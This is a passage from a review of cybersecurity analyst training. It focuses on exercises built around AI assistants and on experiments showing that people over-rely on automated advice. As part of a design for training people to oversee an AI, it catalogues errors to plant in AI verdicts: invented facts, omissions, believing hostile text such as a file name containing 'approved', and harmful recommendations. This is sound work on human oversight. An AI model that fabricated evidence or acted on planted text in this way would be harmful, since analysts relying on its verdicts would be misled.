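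*Toss If Perishable* (Hahn, Cherry and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder second scenario. It brings the total to 25 trainees over five sessions, four of whom came back after the first scenario. Attackers break into a web shop through log4j, take over the company's mail server and then lock its machines with ransomware. Of nine trainees, two asked for the lists of running services and programs, and three asked for the folder that held the stolen password database. The researchers did not score this scenario as they had the first, because every trainee would have counted as incomplete.

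The researchers had also replaced spoken requests for records with written ones, and found that trainees learned less from each other because they could no longer overhear the conversations. Trainees in both scenarios struggled to write up their reasoning, so the researchers plan to provide a report template and a short lesson on reporting.

The students liked the exercise. One who had worked in a SOC said it "pushed me to think outside the box". But Hahn and colleagues claim more than their evidence supports. They write that all trainees were successful in their investigations, although by their own count only seven of the 16 in the first scenario understood the whole incident. They also write that the sessions changed trainees' behaviour towards that of a successful analyst. They had no comparison group and didn't test the trainees beforehand, so students who reasoned well during the Mock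 SOC may have reasoned just as well before it.

The exercise is based on practitioners' view that tool skills fade and reasoning lasts. This is plausible but also untested, since neither study measured forgetting. Reasoning and tool use are also hard to separate in practice. In the backup case, the analyst needed to suspect that a one-week search was too short and know how to run a longer one. An experiment could assign some beginners to a tool-free exercise and others to one with a SIEM, then give both groups a new incident in a SIEM that neither had used. If practitioners are right, the tool-free group should do at least as well.

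### Scores during the exercise, opinions afterwards

T1GER and the Mock SOC are typical in whom they tested, though T1GER's random assignment makes it unusually rigorous. Both recorded performance as well as opinions. Other evaluations tend to lean one way:

- Seda (2022), in *Reinforcing Cybersecurity Hands-on Training With Adaptive Learning*, examined 95 students in 12 training sessions. Only 45 finished without displaying a solution. Counting everyone who reaches the end would therefore greatly overstate how many could do the work, and Seda argues for offering easier tasks to students who are struggling.
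- *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (2026) tracked 76 learners in 23 teams through as many as 18 milestones in tabletop exercises. The aim was to find what predicts a team's success in the exercise, which is a different matter from whether the exercise makes teams better.
- *Bridging Cybersecurity Practice and Law* (2025) reports that computer science and law students felt confident about following an incident response procedure after a course. Its course evaluation consists of students' ratings.
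- Help Net Security's *A look inside 1,000 cyber range events* describes figures from CMD+CTRL Security, whose report credits cyber range training with improving repeat participants' performance by more than 120% over time. The repeat participants also solved nearly twice as many challenges as first-timers.

Counting T1GER and the Mock SOC, five evaluations included some measure of performance and at least three included trainees' opinions. None measured performance on the job.

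The commercial figures look the most impressive but are among the hardest to interpret. Suppose five of the ten people at an event solve 16 challenges each and the other five solve four each, for an average of ten. If only the stronger five come back and again solve 16 each, repeat participants will appear 60% better than first-timers although nobody has learned anything. Familiarity with the platform would also raise scores without making anyone better at their job.

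Reviews of the field report similar findings. Vykopal and colleagues searched the literature on tabletop exercises in computing and found 140 candidate papers, of which 14 met their criteria. Only two of these dealt with assessing trainees, and a third studied facilitators' mistakes. Six evaluated the exercise itself, mostly through discussion and feedback afterwards, and none used a specific research method. Many of the exercises trained people already in work, such as staff at energy and water companies, so researchers missed a chance to follow them up.

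Reviews of hands-on training have found plenty of research on related subjects. *Applications of Educational Data Mining and Learning Analytics* (2023) selected 35 of 3,021 papers that analyse data trainees generate, such as the commands they type. *A Survey of Cyber Range Training Exercise Scenario Description Generation and Execution* identified 107 studies on how to describe and run scenarios. *An Evidence-Based Curriculum Initiative for Hardware Reverse Engineering Education* (2024), which covers courses on taking apart computer chips and circuits, found no agreement on how rigorously to evaluate a course, and reports that a 2020 review found the same for cybersecurity education in general.

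*A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods* is more encouraging, as most of the 142 papers it covers report positive effects. But it concerns the security behaviour of ordinary employees, and teaching office staff to be wary of suspicious emails is a much narrower task than teaching an analyst to investigate an unfamiliar alert.

None of these studies measures retention or transfer among working analysts. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (Le, 2026) rates support for a claim as "limited" if it rests on a single study or on people who differ materially from those the claim is about. By that standard, the evidence that cyber range exercises improve working analysts is limited at best, because the strongest trial tested students and did not compare training with no training.

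Glas and colleagues say that a longer study is critical but difficult, because Tier 1 analysts often leave within a year. The SOC in their trial had also trained only about 30 junior analysts in 18 months. At that rate, it would need almost ten years to reach the 198 participants they had planned for, so several SOCs would have to pool their recruits.

The SOCs could start half of the recruits on the exercise immediately and the other half a few months later, so that nobody misses out. The skills test by Radu and colleagues already has a version for analysts after three months on the job, which could measure what each group remembers. Before the second group starts training, the SOCs could also measure transfer to real work by replaying recorded attacks into the live queue, as Kersten and colleagues did, and counting how many each group escalates.

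## How have exercises with AI assistants been built and tested?

Replaying recorded attacks would show how well new analysts investigate on their own. Some newer exercises also include an AI, and what trainees can learn from it depends on its role. The AI can act as a colleague or tutor and answer questions, serve as an assistant that trainees may use for the work, or do the work itself while trainees decide whether to accept the result.

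Only that last arrangement gives direct practice in supervision. Students practise investigation when they ask a simulated network team about firewall traffic, and delegation when they ask a language model to write a script. To practise supervision, they need AI verdicts with deliberately planted errors among them. Published studies of exercises mostly cover AI as a colleague, tutor or assistant. Bono's phishing trial included planted errors but did not try to improve analysts' judgement.

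### Colleagues who may not give the answer

Higgins, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *EduSOC*, describe a browser-based SOC simulation for university students. The software generates a continuous stream of alerts for events such as suspicious logins, malware and data theft. It gives each alert a hidden label, either genuine incident or false positive, and creates matching sign-in, firewall, email and other records. Up to 15 teams can investigate the same stream in separate rooms. The instructor can see the labels, add incidents and change the pace.

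Students can question five AI responders, which play the triage desk, local IT support, the network team, the team that manages accounts, and the incident lead. Each has limited knowledge, so students have to work out whom to ask. For example, the network responder can discuss unusual outgoing connections but can't confirm who owns an account, and the accounts responder can discuss sign-ins but can't investigate malware on a laptop.

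A language model writes the replies using facts supplied by ordinary program code. For each alert, the code works out what each team would know and passes those findings to the model with the recent conversation. The model's instructions forbid it to reveal the hidden label or confirm a student's conclusion, and tell it to name the kind of evidence to look at without quoting the decisive log line. For a suspicious login, the accounts responder might report several failed attempts followed by an unusual success, and suggest checking the authentication records. The student still has to read those records and decide. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that such instructions can't guarantee consistent behaviour.

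A session lasts about 90 minutes, including a briefing and a debrief. For each alert they investigate, students submit a classification, their confidence in it, their reasons and a recommended action.

Higgins and colleagues tried EduSOC with three university classes. Before and after the exercise, fifty students completed questionnaires that contained ten multiple-choice questions on SOC work and five items on how capable they felt of doing it.

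| Class | Students | Knowledge, of 10 | Change | Confidence, of 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management undergraduates | 11 | 7.18 to 7.27 | +0.09 | 3.02 to 3.64 | +0.62 |
| Security postgraduates | 19 | 6.00 to 7.95 | +1.95 | 3.29 to 3.56 | +0.26 |
| IT and management undergraduates | 20 | 6.60 to 6.90 | +0.30 | 3.14 to 3.51 | +0.37 |
| All | 50 | 6.50 to 7.38 | +0.88 | 3.17 to 3.56 | +0.38 |

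Most of the overall rise in knowledge came from the security postgraduates, who account for about 37 of the 44 additional correct answers. The management undergraduates' test scores barely rose, but their confidence rose the most. Because there were only 11 of them, chance could easily explain why their confidence rose more than the postgraduates' did, but it is much less likely to explain the difference in knowledge. For training in AI supervision, the safe reading is that trainees' confidence does not show how much they have learned.

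The study had no control group, and students answered the same ten questions twice, so some of the gain may come from having seen the questions or from the briefing. The postgraduates started with the lowest scores. They had the most room to improve, and a class that scores low partly through bad luck tends to do better the second time. Because students worked in teams, their scores were probably not independent, so the published 95% interval for the average gain, 0.31 to 1.45 points, is probably too narrow.

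EduSOC collects better evidence than these questionnaires because it stores students' classifications and confidence alongside the true labels. Higgins and colleagues could have used this data to calculate how often teams were right and whether confident teams were right more often, but their published results cover only questionnaires and comments. One student wrote that "the chatbots were useful, they guided me on what to search". Others found the replies vague or inconsistent, or didn't know which responder to ask.

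### Teammates and tutors

*AgentBnB* (Anwar and Liu, 2025) turns the tabletop card game Backdoors & Breaches into a single-player browser game. The game hides four cards that represent the stages of an attack. On each turn, the player and several AI teammates choose an investigative procedure and roll a 20-sided die, and the procedure works on 11 or higher. Even a sensible choice fails half the time unless the procedure has a bonus, so winning is a poor measure of skill.

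A separate AI tutor answers questions using 77 web pages cited on the game's cards. Its instructions set out eight levels of help. The tutor should first wait, then ask the player to explain a choice, and only later offer clues, narrow the search or reveal part of the solution. It should give the full solution only at the end of the session or once the player has met the objectives.

Four graduate students, two with no cybersecurity experience and two who had taken an introductory course, each played for about an hour. Afterwards, they rated how likely they were to use the AI version to prepare for a job interview at 4.25 out of 5 on average, against 2.25 for the card game alone. The question favoured the AI version, since the card game needs a group and a human facilitator, and nobody played the card game during the study. All four answered all three knowledge questions correctly, but they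 had not been tested beforehand, and one failed an attention check. The pilot shows that people can play the game, but it provides no evidence that they learn from it.

*Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, analysed 142,526 messages that 309 students sent to an AI tutor while solving security challenges during a 15-week course. The tutor could see the student's latest file and recent commands, but not the solution, and was instructed to guide students with questions. Students asked for the solution outright in only 3.5% of messages.

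Tompkins and colleagues sorted the conversations into three styles. Short ones had few turns. "Proactive" ones tended to start with a specific question. "Reactive" ones tended to start with a confused student, who often went on to paste in code and error messages repeatedly. In all nine parts of the course, students completed challenges at least as often after proactive conversations as after reactive ones. The gap grew from under 1% in the introductory material to 14.3% in the most advanced. Better students may ask better questions, and an observational study can't rule out that explanation. A trainer could test it by teaching half of a class to ask specific questions and comparing the two halves' results.

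### An assistant in a 24-hour competition

In a capture-the-flag competition, players solve security puzzles to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, and submit it for points. For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran a 24-hour competition on a university campus, with 17 new challenges worth 7,700 points. Of the 95 people who competed, 41, mostly undergraduates, joined the study. They could use a chat assistant that gave access to several of Anthropic's Claude models, and the researchers kept the logs. The analysis covers 2,299 messages from 38 people.

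Players didn't use the assistant as they had expected to. Beforehand, 80% said they would work with it by trial and error, and 41% expected to reject some of its suggestions. In practice, players most often pasted in the whole challenge with a request such as "solve this", and they rejected fewer than 1% of the assistant's suggested commands. The median time between a suggested command and the player's message reporting its output was 23 seconds, which left little time to read the command as well as run it.

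This looks like automation bias, but players who ran a command without reading it lost only time if it was wrong, and they could tell from the flag whether they had succeeded. A SOC analyst who accepts a wrong "benign" verdict may never find out. The logs therefore show how people delegate under time pressure when they can easily test the answer. They don't measure how well the same people would judge a verdict they can't test.

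Skill affected what players got from the assistant. Players who reported more experience using AI on security challenges succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with less. Tang and colleagues attribute this to better prompts. However, they measured experience by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI, which may partly reflect general ability. A challenge author who read several of the logs found that strong players gave the assistant hypotheses and relevant tool output. Weaker players often spent a long time on an approach that could not work, and some repeatedly asked for the answer.

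Tang and colleagues also gave the challenges to AI agents working alone. They tested four agents with three models each, allowing up to three attempts per challenge. The best combination solved 12 of the 17 challenges and scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100 in fees. The weakest combination solved one challenge. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so a current agent would probably score higher.

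The developers of the best agent then returned to the five challenges it had failed and gave it occasional help. It solved two more, which raised its score to 5,700, enough to have won the competition. In one of those two, the agent had used up its budget trying to start a program that needed a screen, on a machine without one. A person told it to read the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and prompted it to inspect more of the code. The helpers were experts who knew which challenges had gone wrong, so a typical player might not be able to do the same. The example does illustrate noticing when an agent is stuck, a supervisory skill that a list of verdicts can't test.

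Competition rules can also require players to show their work. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes an international competition in which teams may steer a language model themselves, build an agent that works alone, or combine the two. Teams must submit their complete conversation logs or the agent's record of its actions, and they get no points for a challenge if the record contains a correct flag but doesn't show how it was found. Autonomous and combined approaches had higher completion rates on challenges that needed repeated testing and use of tools, but teams chose their own approach, so their skill may explain some of the difference. The marking rule would also suit a supervision exercise, because a trainee can reject a wrong verdict by luck.

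### CyberAlly and the fading habit of checking

The published exercise closest to real supervision is the one Mohsin and colleagues used to illustrate their levels of autonomy. A defending team used the researchers' assistant, CyberAlly, during simulated attacks on a port, in a cyber range with 55 virtual machines. The attackers tried to falsify water-depth sensor readings, disrupt a conveyor belt that loads iron ore, and interfere with a driverless train. CyberAlly ranked alerts, gathered evidence, opened tickets and recommended responses, and analysts had to approve major actions.

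Mohsin and colleagues report large improvements:

| Measure | Before | With CyberAlly |
|---|---|---|
| False positives among alerts | 70% | 35% |
| Time to investigate | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Time to respond | 8 hours | 90 minutes |
| Tickets opened automatically | 10% | 75% |

The CyberAlly paper doesn't describe a comparison group or explain how the "before" figures were measured. CyberAlly had also been trained on two years of simulated incidents and data from five exercises in the same programme, so its training data may have included similar attacks. A SOC should not expect the same savings from a tool that is new to its network.

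The account of how analysts behaved is more useful for training. At first they verified everything CyberAlly suggested. As it proved accurate, they checked less, and by the last scenario it was handling most routine work by itself. Mohsin and colleagues present this as trust that the assistant had earned and say that its mistakes were rare, but they don't report how many it made or how many the analysts caught. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether the analysts' growing trust was justified or was automation bias. Planting a few errors in the last scenario would have shown whether the analysts could still catch them.

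### Oversight exercises on the market

Several companies now sell or promote practice in supervising AI:

- SimSpace's *Outperform* advertises "AI Oversight Training", which teaches people to monitor AI-driven security work and intervene in it, and assessments of how well analysts work with AI tools.
- SimSpace's *Human analysts and AI agents* recommends replaying known incidents, among other joint exercises, so that teams agree when to defer to an agent and when to override it.
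- Cloud Range's *When You Train Your SOC, Don’t Forget the AI* argues that range exercises should teach analysts to check AI alerts against independent records before acting.
- Hack The Box, a training company, launched a range in December 2025 that evaluates AI agents and human operators side by side, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

None of these has a known published evaluation. A buyer could ask whether the exercise includes wrong AI verdicts, how many each trainee sees, and whether the score also counts correct verdicts that the trainee rejected.

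*SOC Analyst Simulation* (Straight, 2025), a free classroom activity, gives American high-school students an hour to respond to an attack on a manufacturer. A fictional AI called SentinelAI recommends disconnecting 47 workstations, with over 90% confidence that an attack is under way. The students decide whether to follow the advice, weighing it against a shift change, when 200 workers need those machines. The AI's report includes a note that it doesn't consider production schedules or deadlines.

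This exercise gives good practice in judging a recommended action, but not in judging a verdict, because every record supports the AI's report of an attack. A backup account that normally works at 02:00 has signed in to dozens of machines at about 07:00, and one workstation contains a known hacking tool, so a student who believes whatever the AI reports will be right about the attack. The debrief questions cover what SentinelAI did well and where human judgement mattered most, but not what it got wrong. Straight reports no results. An instructor could add a second case in which the account signs in early because the IT department has moved the backup, and the AI wrongly reports an attack.

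### An exercise in which the AI is sometimes wrong

A trainer could build a fuller exercise from parts that already exist. The first requirement is a reliable answer key. *Model-Based Authoring of SOC Simulation Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Härer, 2026) describes a method that fixes an incident's events, objects and evidence before a language model writes any of the text. Härer tried it on one exercise, in which a phishing email leads to ransomware, and the exercise ran in a simulated SOC. Fixing the facts first is useful for supervision training because, if the model invented details freely, the trainer could not tell a deliberately planted error from an accidental one.

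The trainer then writes an AI report for each case and puts errors into some of them. The earlier case of the file server suggests six types:

| Seeded error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The AI calls an approved backup data theft | The change ticket and matching volumes |
| Missed attack | The AI calls a theft a scheduled backup | Storage records that account for 12 GB of the 40 GB |
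| Invented fact | The report lists a web address that is in no log | A search for the address |
| Omission | The summary leaves out a sign-in from the accounts department | The sign-in log |
| Hostile text believed | The AI closes a case because a file name includes "approved" | Asking who could have chosen the name |
| Harmful action | The AI recommends disabling an account that the real backup needs | A check of what depends on the account |

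Some of the invented facts and harmful recommendations should appear in reports with correct verdicts, as in the stolen-password case. The exercise also needs correct verdicts that look doubtful, or trainees could score well by rejecting every surprising verdict. Some attacks should appear only among the alerts that the AI did not flag, so that trainees practise looking for attacks it missed.

It is harder to decide how often the AI should be wrong. If a third of its verdicts are wrong, trainees will get plenty of practice at catching errors but may learn to distrust a tool that is usually right. If the rate is realistic, they will see few errors. The phishing trial had two wrong verdicts in every 25, or 8%. One compromise is for trainees to practise on cases with many errors and then take a test at the error rate the SOC has measured for its own tool. They should know what analysts would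 know on the job, such as the tool's usual accuracy, but not how many errors the test contains.

For each case, the software should record:

1. the trainee's decision to accept the AI verdict, reject it or ask for help
2. the trainee's confidence that the decision is right, from 50% to 100%
3. the records the trainee opened and the time spent
4. one sentence giving the reason

The confidence ratings show whether trainees know when they might be wrong. A common measure is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A trainee who is 90% confident and wrong scores 0.81, while one who is 60% confident and wrong scores 0.36. Lower scores are better, so confident mistakes are penalized most. Trainees who ask for help need separate scoring, because asking is sometimes the best answer.

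In the debrief, the trainer shows the evidence for each seeded error and uses the exercise log to find out why trainees missed it. One trainee may never have opened the sign-in log, another may have misread it, and a third may have noticed the odd sign-in but accepted the AI's verdict because it sounded confident. Each needs a different lesson. The trainer should also go over the correct verdicts that trainees rejected, and point out every invented fact so that nobody leaves believing it.

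As in the phishing trial, some trainees should judge the same cases without seeing the AI's work, to separate hard cases from those where the AI misled people.

### How many seeded errors are enough?

A trainee who catches four of five seeded errors has a score of 80%. But five errors are a small sample of all the errors the trainee might meet, and the true catch rate could be much higher or lower. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate that uncertainty. If p is the share of errors caught, n the number of seeded errors and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

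(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For four out of five, this gives 0.67 ± 0.29, or about 38% to 96%, so the trainee might miss most errors or hardly any. For 40 out of 50, the score is still 80%, but the interval narrows to 0.78 ± 0.11, or about 67% to 89%.

The difference matters if a SOC uses the score to decide who may close cases alone. With five errors and a pass mark of four, a trainee who catches half of such errors in the long run would pass 19% of the time, and one who catches 80% would fail 26% of the time. With 50 errors and a pass mark of 35, the weaker trainee would pass less than 1% of the time, and the stronger one would fail about 3% of the time.

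At a realistic error rate, such as 8% of verdicts, a trainee has to judge 625 cases to meet 50 errors, which takes 52 hours at five minutes each. A SOC could spread the work out by putting one seeded case into each analyst's live queue every shift, which would take about ten weeks at five shifts a week. The analysts would have to agree to this, and the SOC would need a safeguard to stop anyone from disconnecting a real machine because of a fake case.

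The other half of the score, how often a trainee rejects good advice, is easier to measure. The same 625 cases would include 575 correct verdicts, so even a few sessions give a fair estimate. A short test can therefore identify a trainee who distrusts everything, but it can't reliably identify one who misses errors.

Pooling results across a class helps to judge the course but not individual students. Ten trainees who see five errors each provide 50 answers, but answers from the same person tend to be alike. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the 50 answers carry about as much information as 28 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 62% to 91%. The trainees should also see different errors, because if all 50 answers concern the same five, the result may reflect how convincing those five were.

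The same arithmetic shows how large a trial of such an exercise would need to be. Suppose untrained analysts catch 54% of missed attacks, as in the phishing trial, and the trainer hopes to raise this to 74%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, each group would need to judge about 86 seeded errors if every answer were independent. With five errors per person and the same correlation of 0.2, each group would need just over 30 trainees, a number that a large university course or several SOCs working together could recruit.

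## Can people be trained to catch an AI's mistakes?

Recruiting 60 analysts for such a trial would take a while, but psychologists have run smaller experiments on the same problem using simulated cockpits and process plants, mock hiring decisions and invented criminal cases. Some researchers warned people about automation bias, some let trainees experience the software's failures, and some had people judge a case before seeing the software's answer. Giving people feedback on each decision is another obvious method, but there is much less evidence for it.

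### Better judgement or more suspicion?

A trainee who rejects more wrong verdicts after a course may have become better at recognising them, or may simply be rejecting more verdicts of every kind. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates the two. Let H be the share of malicious cases that a person calls malicious, and F the share of harmless cases that the person calls malicious. The ability to tell them apart is

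d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who flags both kinds equally often has a d′ of 0, however suspicious they are.

In the phishing trial, among emails the agent had called harmless, analysts who saw its verdicts flagged 54% of the malicious ones and 14% of the harmless ones (d′ of about 1.2). Analysts who saw no verdicts flagged 83% and 35% (d′ of about 1.3). The two groups were about equally good at telling the emails apart, so seeing a "not malicious" verdict mainly made analysts less willing to flag an email. These estimates are rough, because each analyst judged only one malicious email of this kind. But if they are right, a course that only makes analysts warier would catch the missed attacks and also bring back the false alarms.

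### Warning people about automation bias

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes experiments in which students flew a simplified aircraft on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed certain points. In one experiment with 80 students, half had a software aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid did not announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

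The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew that the gauges were always accurate. They even underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. Knowing that software makes mistakes is evidently not enough to make people check it.

A second experiment tested whether training helps. Skitka assigned 144 students to work alone or in pairs, which made 96 crews, and gave each crew one of three briefings before a short practice session:

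| Briefing | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the instruments | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid against the instruments | 3.31 |
| People rely too much on such aids, in these two ways, so you must check | 2.59 |

Explaining automation bias to crews cut their errors of commission by about a third compared with the ordinary briefing, a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations. That is a substantial effect for a few minutes of instruction, but the crews who heard the explanation still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The explanation had no effect on errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

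Skitka reports an F value of 12.80 for the effect of training, but the published averages and standard deviations give a value of about 3.8 if the three groups were the same size. With the lower value, the briefing on automation bias still did better than the ordinary one, but its lead over the "you must check" briefing could be due to chance.

Two other measures in the experiment did not reduce either kind of error. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, much like the notice under many AI tools that asks users to check the answer. In half of the crews, a second student shared responsibility for monitoring while doing multiplication problems. A SOC that requires a second analyst to approve an AI agent's actions shouldn't assume that a busy colleague will catch what the first analyst missed.

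Warnings can also change how people check without changing what they decide. In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues asked 93 people, mostly students, to pick the five best of ten job applicants for each of two posts. A dashboard rated the applicants, overrating two and underrating one for each post. One group learned that similar systems make errors and that they should check the ratings. Another learned that European law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to justify it. A control group received only basic instructions.

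| | Warned about errors | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first post | 15.2 | 8.3 |
| Correct choices, first post, of 5 | 4.39 | 4.10 |
| Correct choices, second post, of 5 | 4.39 | 4.46 |
| Own rating of their decisions, 1–5 | 4.26 | 3.72 |

The warned group opened far more of the detailed pages and felt better about their decisions, but they didn't choose reliably better applicants. The task was easy (every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five), and a study with groups of about 30 would usually miss a difference as small as the one for the first post. Reminding people of their legal responsibility had no reliable effect on their checking or choices, so telling analysts that they remain accountable for an AI's verdicts may not achieve much.

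Kupfer and colleagues also found that people who checked more chose better applicants, and they recommend warnings partly for that reason. But when a warning led people to check more, their choices did not clearly improve. Careful people may both check more and choose better, in which case making others check more won't give them the same judgement.

The warning doesn't seem to have slowed people down. Excluding time on the overview page, the warned group spent 231 seconds on the first post and 337 on the second, compared with 310 and 344 for the control group. The warning also didn't make people reject good ratings in general, since that would have reduced their number of correct choices. Skitka gives no figures for how the briefed crews responded to correct instructions, so part of their improvement could be general distrust. Both experiments tested people in the same session as the warning,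 so neither shows whether it works a week later.

In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts were first told how accurate the agent was, which is close to a warning. They still accepted about half of the wrong verdicts. The trial had no group that saw the verdicts without the accuracy figures, so it is unclear whether the figures helped.

A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic than these experiments. It concludes that automation bias affects beginners and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The flight experiment is consistent with that if "prevented" means eliminated. But a one-third reduction in errors of commission would still be useful to a SOC, provided that it lasted and analysts didn't achieve it by rejecting correct verdicts too.

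### Letting trainees experience failures

Trainees may learn more from seeing an aid fail than from being warned that it could. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 people who ran a simulated plant with several tasks to do at once. Software raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the software miss faults, while the others were only told that it might.

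The participants who had experienced missed alarms checked the alarm system more closely afterwards and made fewer errors of omission. They didn't check the software's diagnoses any more closely, and they made as many errors of commission as the others. In Skitka's experiment, by contrast, the briefing reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

This may be because people learn to distrust only the function they have seen fail. Someone who has watched an alarm stay silent learns to check the plant without being prompted, but doesn't learn whether to believe a diagnosis. In a SOC, a trainee who has seen a detector miss an intrusion might search the unflagged logs more often and still accept an AI's wrong explanation of a lead. Training would then need to include both kinds of failure. However, with only 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect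 on errors of commission.

Earlier experiments on process control, which Kupfer and colleagues cite, also found that people who had seen an aid fail in training relied on it less later. This is an improvement only when the aid is wrong. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether the failure was their first or second. Bad experiences with the aid had stronger effects than good ones. If the same is true of analysts, a few planted errors could change their behaviour quickly, but could also leave them too suspicious of a tool that is usually right. A trainer would have to test them on the tool's correct verdicts straight after the exercise to find out.

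The method adds little training time, because trainees can experience failures during practice they would do anyway. Preparing convincing failures is probably the larger burden, and it falls on the trainer.

### Judging the case before seeing the verdict

An alternative to training people with warnings and staged failures is to change the order of work, so that they commit to an answer before the AI can influence them. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with 150 members of the public in Spain. Each read three criminal cases with witness statements and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. The researchers scripted a supposed AI to give the correct answer in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third.

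One group gave their own judgement and then saw the AI's assessment, which they could confirm or change. The other saw the AI's assessment first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement.

| Share of people who were correct | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, when the AI was wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Response to the AI's assessment, when it was wrong | 43% | 34% |
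| Own judgement on both cases where the AI was right | 35% | 63% |

People who judged first were much more accurate before they saw the wrong assessment. Once they saw it, many abandoned a correct answer, and their remaining nine-point advantage over the other group could be due to chance. Judging first also meant doing without the AI's help when it was right. Agudo and colleagues don't report how people who had judged first responded to those correct assessments, so it's unclear from this experiment whether the method makes people reject good advice.

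Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the wrong assessment, while 67 chose "medium", which counted as an error. The wrong advice mostly shifted people from a correct answer to an uncertain one. Uncertainty is of limited use in a courtroom, but an unsure analyst can ask a colleague, so a SOC should count asking for help separately from agreeing with the AI.

A second experiment gave 260 Spanish speakers nine clearer cases, three of which the AI got wrong. On those three, people who judged first were again 9 or 10 points more accurate on a 100-point scale (d of about 0.5) before they saw the AI's assessments than people who saw the AI first. After seeing the assessments, 31% of the people who judged first handled all three cases correctly, compared with 30% of those who saw the AI first.

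Other research has been more favourable to judging before seeing the AI's advice. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on choosing healthier meals, in which people who judged first coped better with wrong AI advice and followed it less often. In Green and Chen's experiment on predicting whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again, people who judged both before and after seeing the software's estimate were the most accurate.

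Agudo and colleagues propose that a person should decide first, the AI should then give a second opinion, and someone else should settle any disagreement, so that the AI's opinion doesn't change the person's first judgement. The phishing trial suggests how much work this would add. Suppose analysts first judged 20 emails that the agent had cleared, one of them malicious, and every disagreement went to a colleague. At the rates above, the colleague would get seven or eight referrals, of which on average fewer than one would be an attack.

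### Experts and the pull of a suggestion

Specialists also sometimes give up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone accepted a wrong estimate from the AI.

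The study shows that experts who can do the task unaided may still abandon a correct answer. Those with more professional experience relied on the AI less. The experts had two weeks to forget their first answers, so the study doesn't test making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer as a working method.

The study also describes a way to measure how far advice moves someone, known as the weight of advice:

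ω = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here I is the person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate. Suppose an analyst puts the probability of an attack at 20%, the AI puts it at 80%, and the analyst settles on 50%. The weight is 30 divided by 60, or 0.5, so the analyst moved halfway to the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

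A trainer who already records confidence could add this measure, calculating it separately for the AI's correct and wrong verdicts. An analyst who gives a weight of 0.8 to correct verdicts and 0.2 to wrong ones is using the AI well. An analyst who gives 0.5 to both is compromising with the AI regardless of whether it is right.

### Learning where a particular AI goes wrong

People who get a blanket warning learn that an AI makes mistakes, but not which ones. Feedback after each decision could teach them which kinds of cases the AI tends to get wrong, which would help them tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Kupfer and colleagues suggest planting errors in the software and pointing them out when users overlook them, though they did not test this. Their participants, like those in the court-case experiments, never learned whether their decisions were right.

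Feedback could help analysts learn where an AI tends to make mistakes. Suppose an AI is wrong on 8% of alerts overall, but on 40% of those involving backups, which make up a tenth of the total. In 200 alerts, it would make 16 mistakes, eight of them on the 20 backup alerts. An analyst who knows this pattern could examine those 20 closely and could catch up to half of all the mistakes. Twenty alerts chosen at random would contain one or two mistakes on average.

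Analysts would struggle to discover this pattern alone. In their first 25 alerts, they would see two or three about backups, and the AI would be wrong on about one of them. They also rarely learn what happened after they closed a ticket. The SOC could check a large sample of past verdicts, work out the error rate for each kind of alert and teach those rates to all analysts, which would take less of each analyst's time than learning case by case.

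Training analysts to catch an AI's mistakes assumes that those mistakes follow patterns an analyst can learn to recognise in advance. If the AI goes wrong for reasons that don't show in the alert, such as a failed search, feedback will only make analysts more suspicious in general. A trial would need to give one group feedback on specific mistakes and another group the same amount of practice without feedback, then test both on new cases that include right and wrong verdicts.

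### When attacks are rare

These results can help a SOC only if the training catches enough mistakes to justify the false alarms it causes when very few verdicts are wrong. In the court-case experiments, the AI was wrong in a third of cases, and the hiring dashboard misrated three applicants in ten. An AI that dismisses alerts may be wrong once in hundreds or thousands of verdicts.

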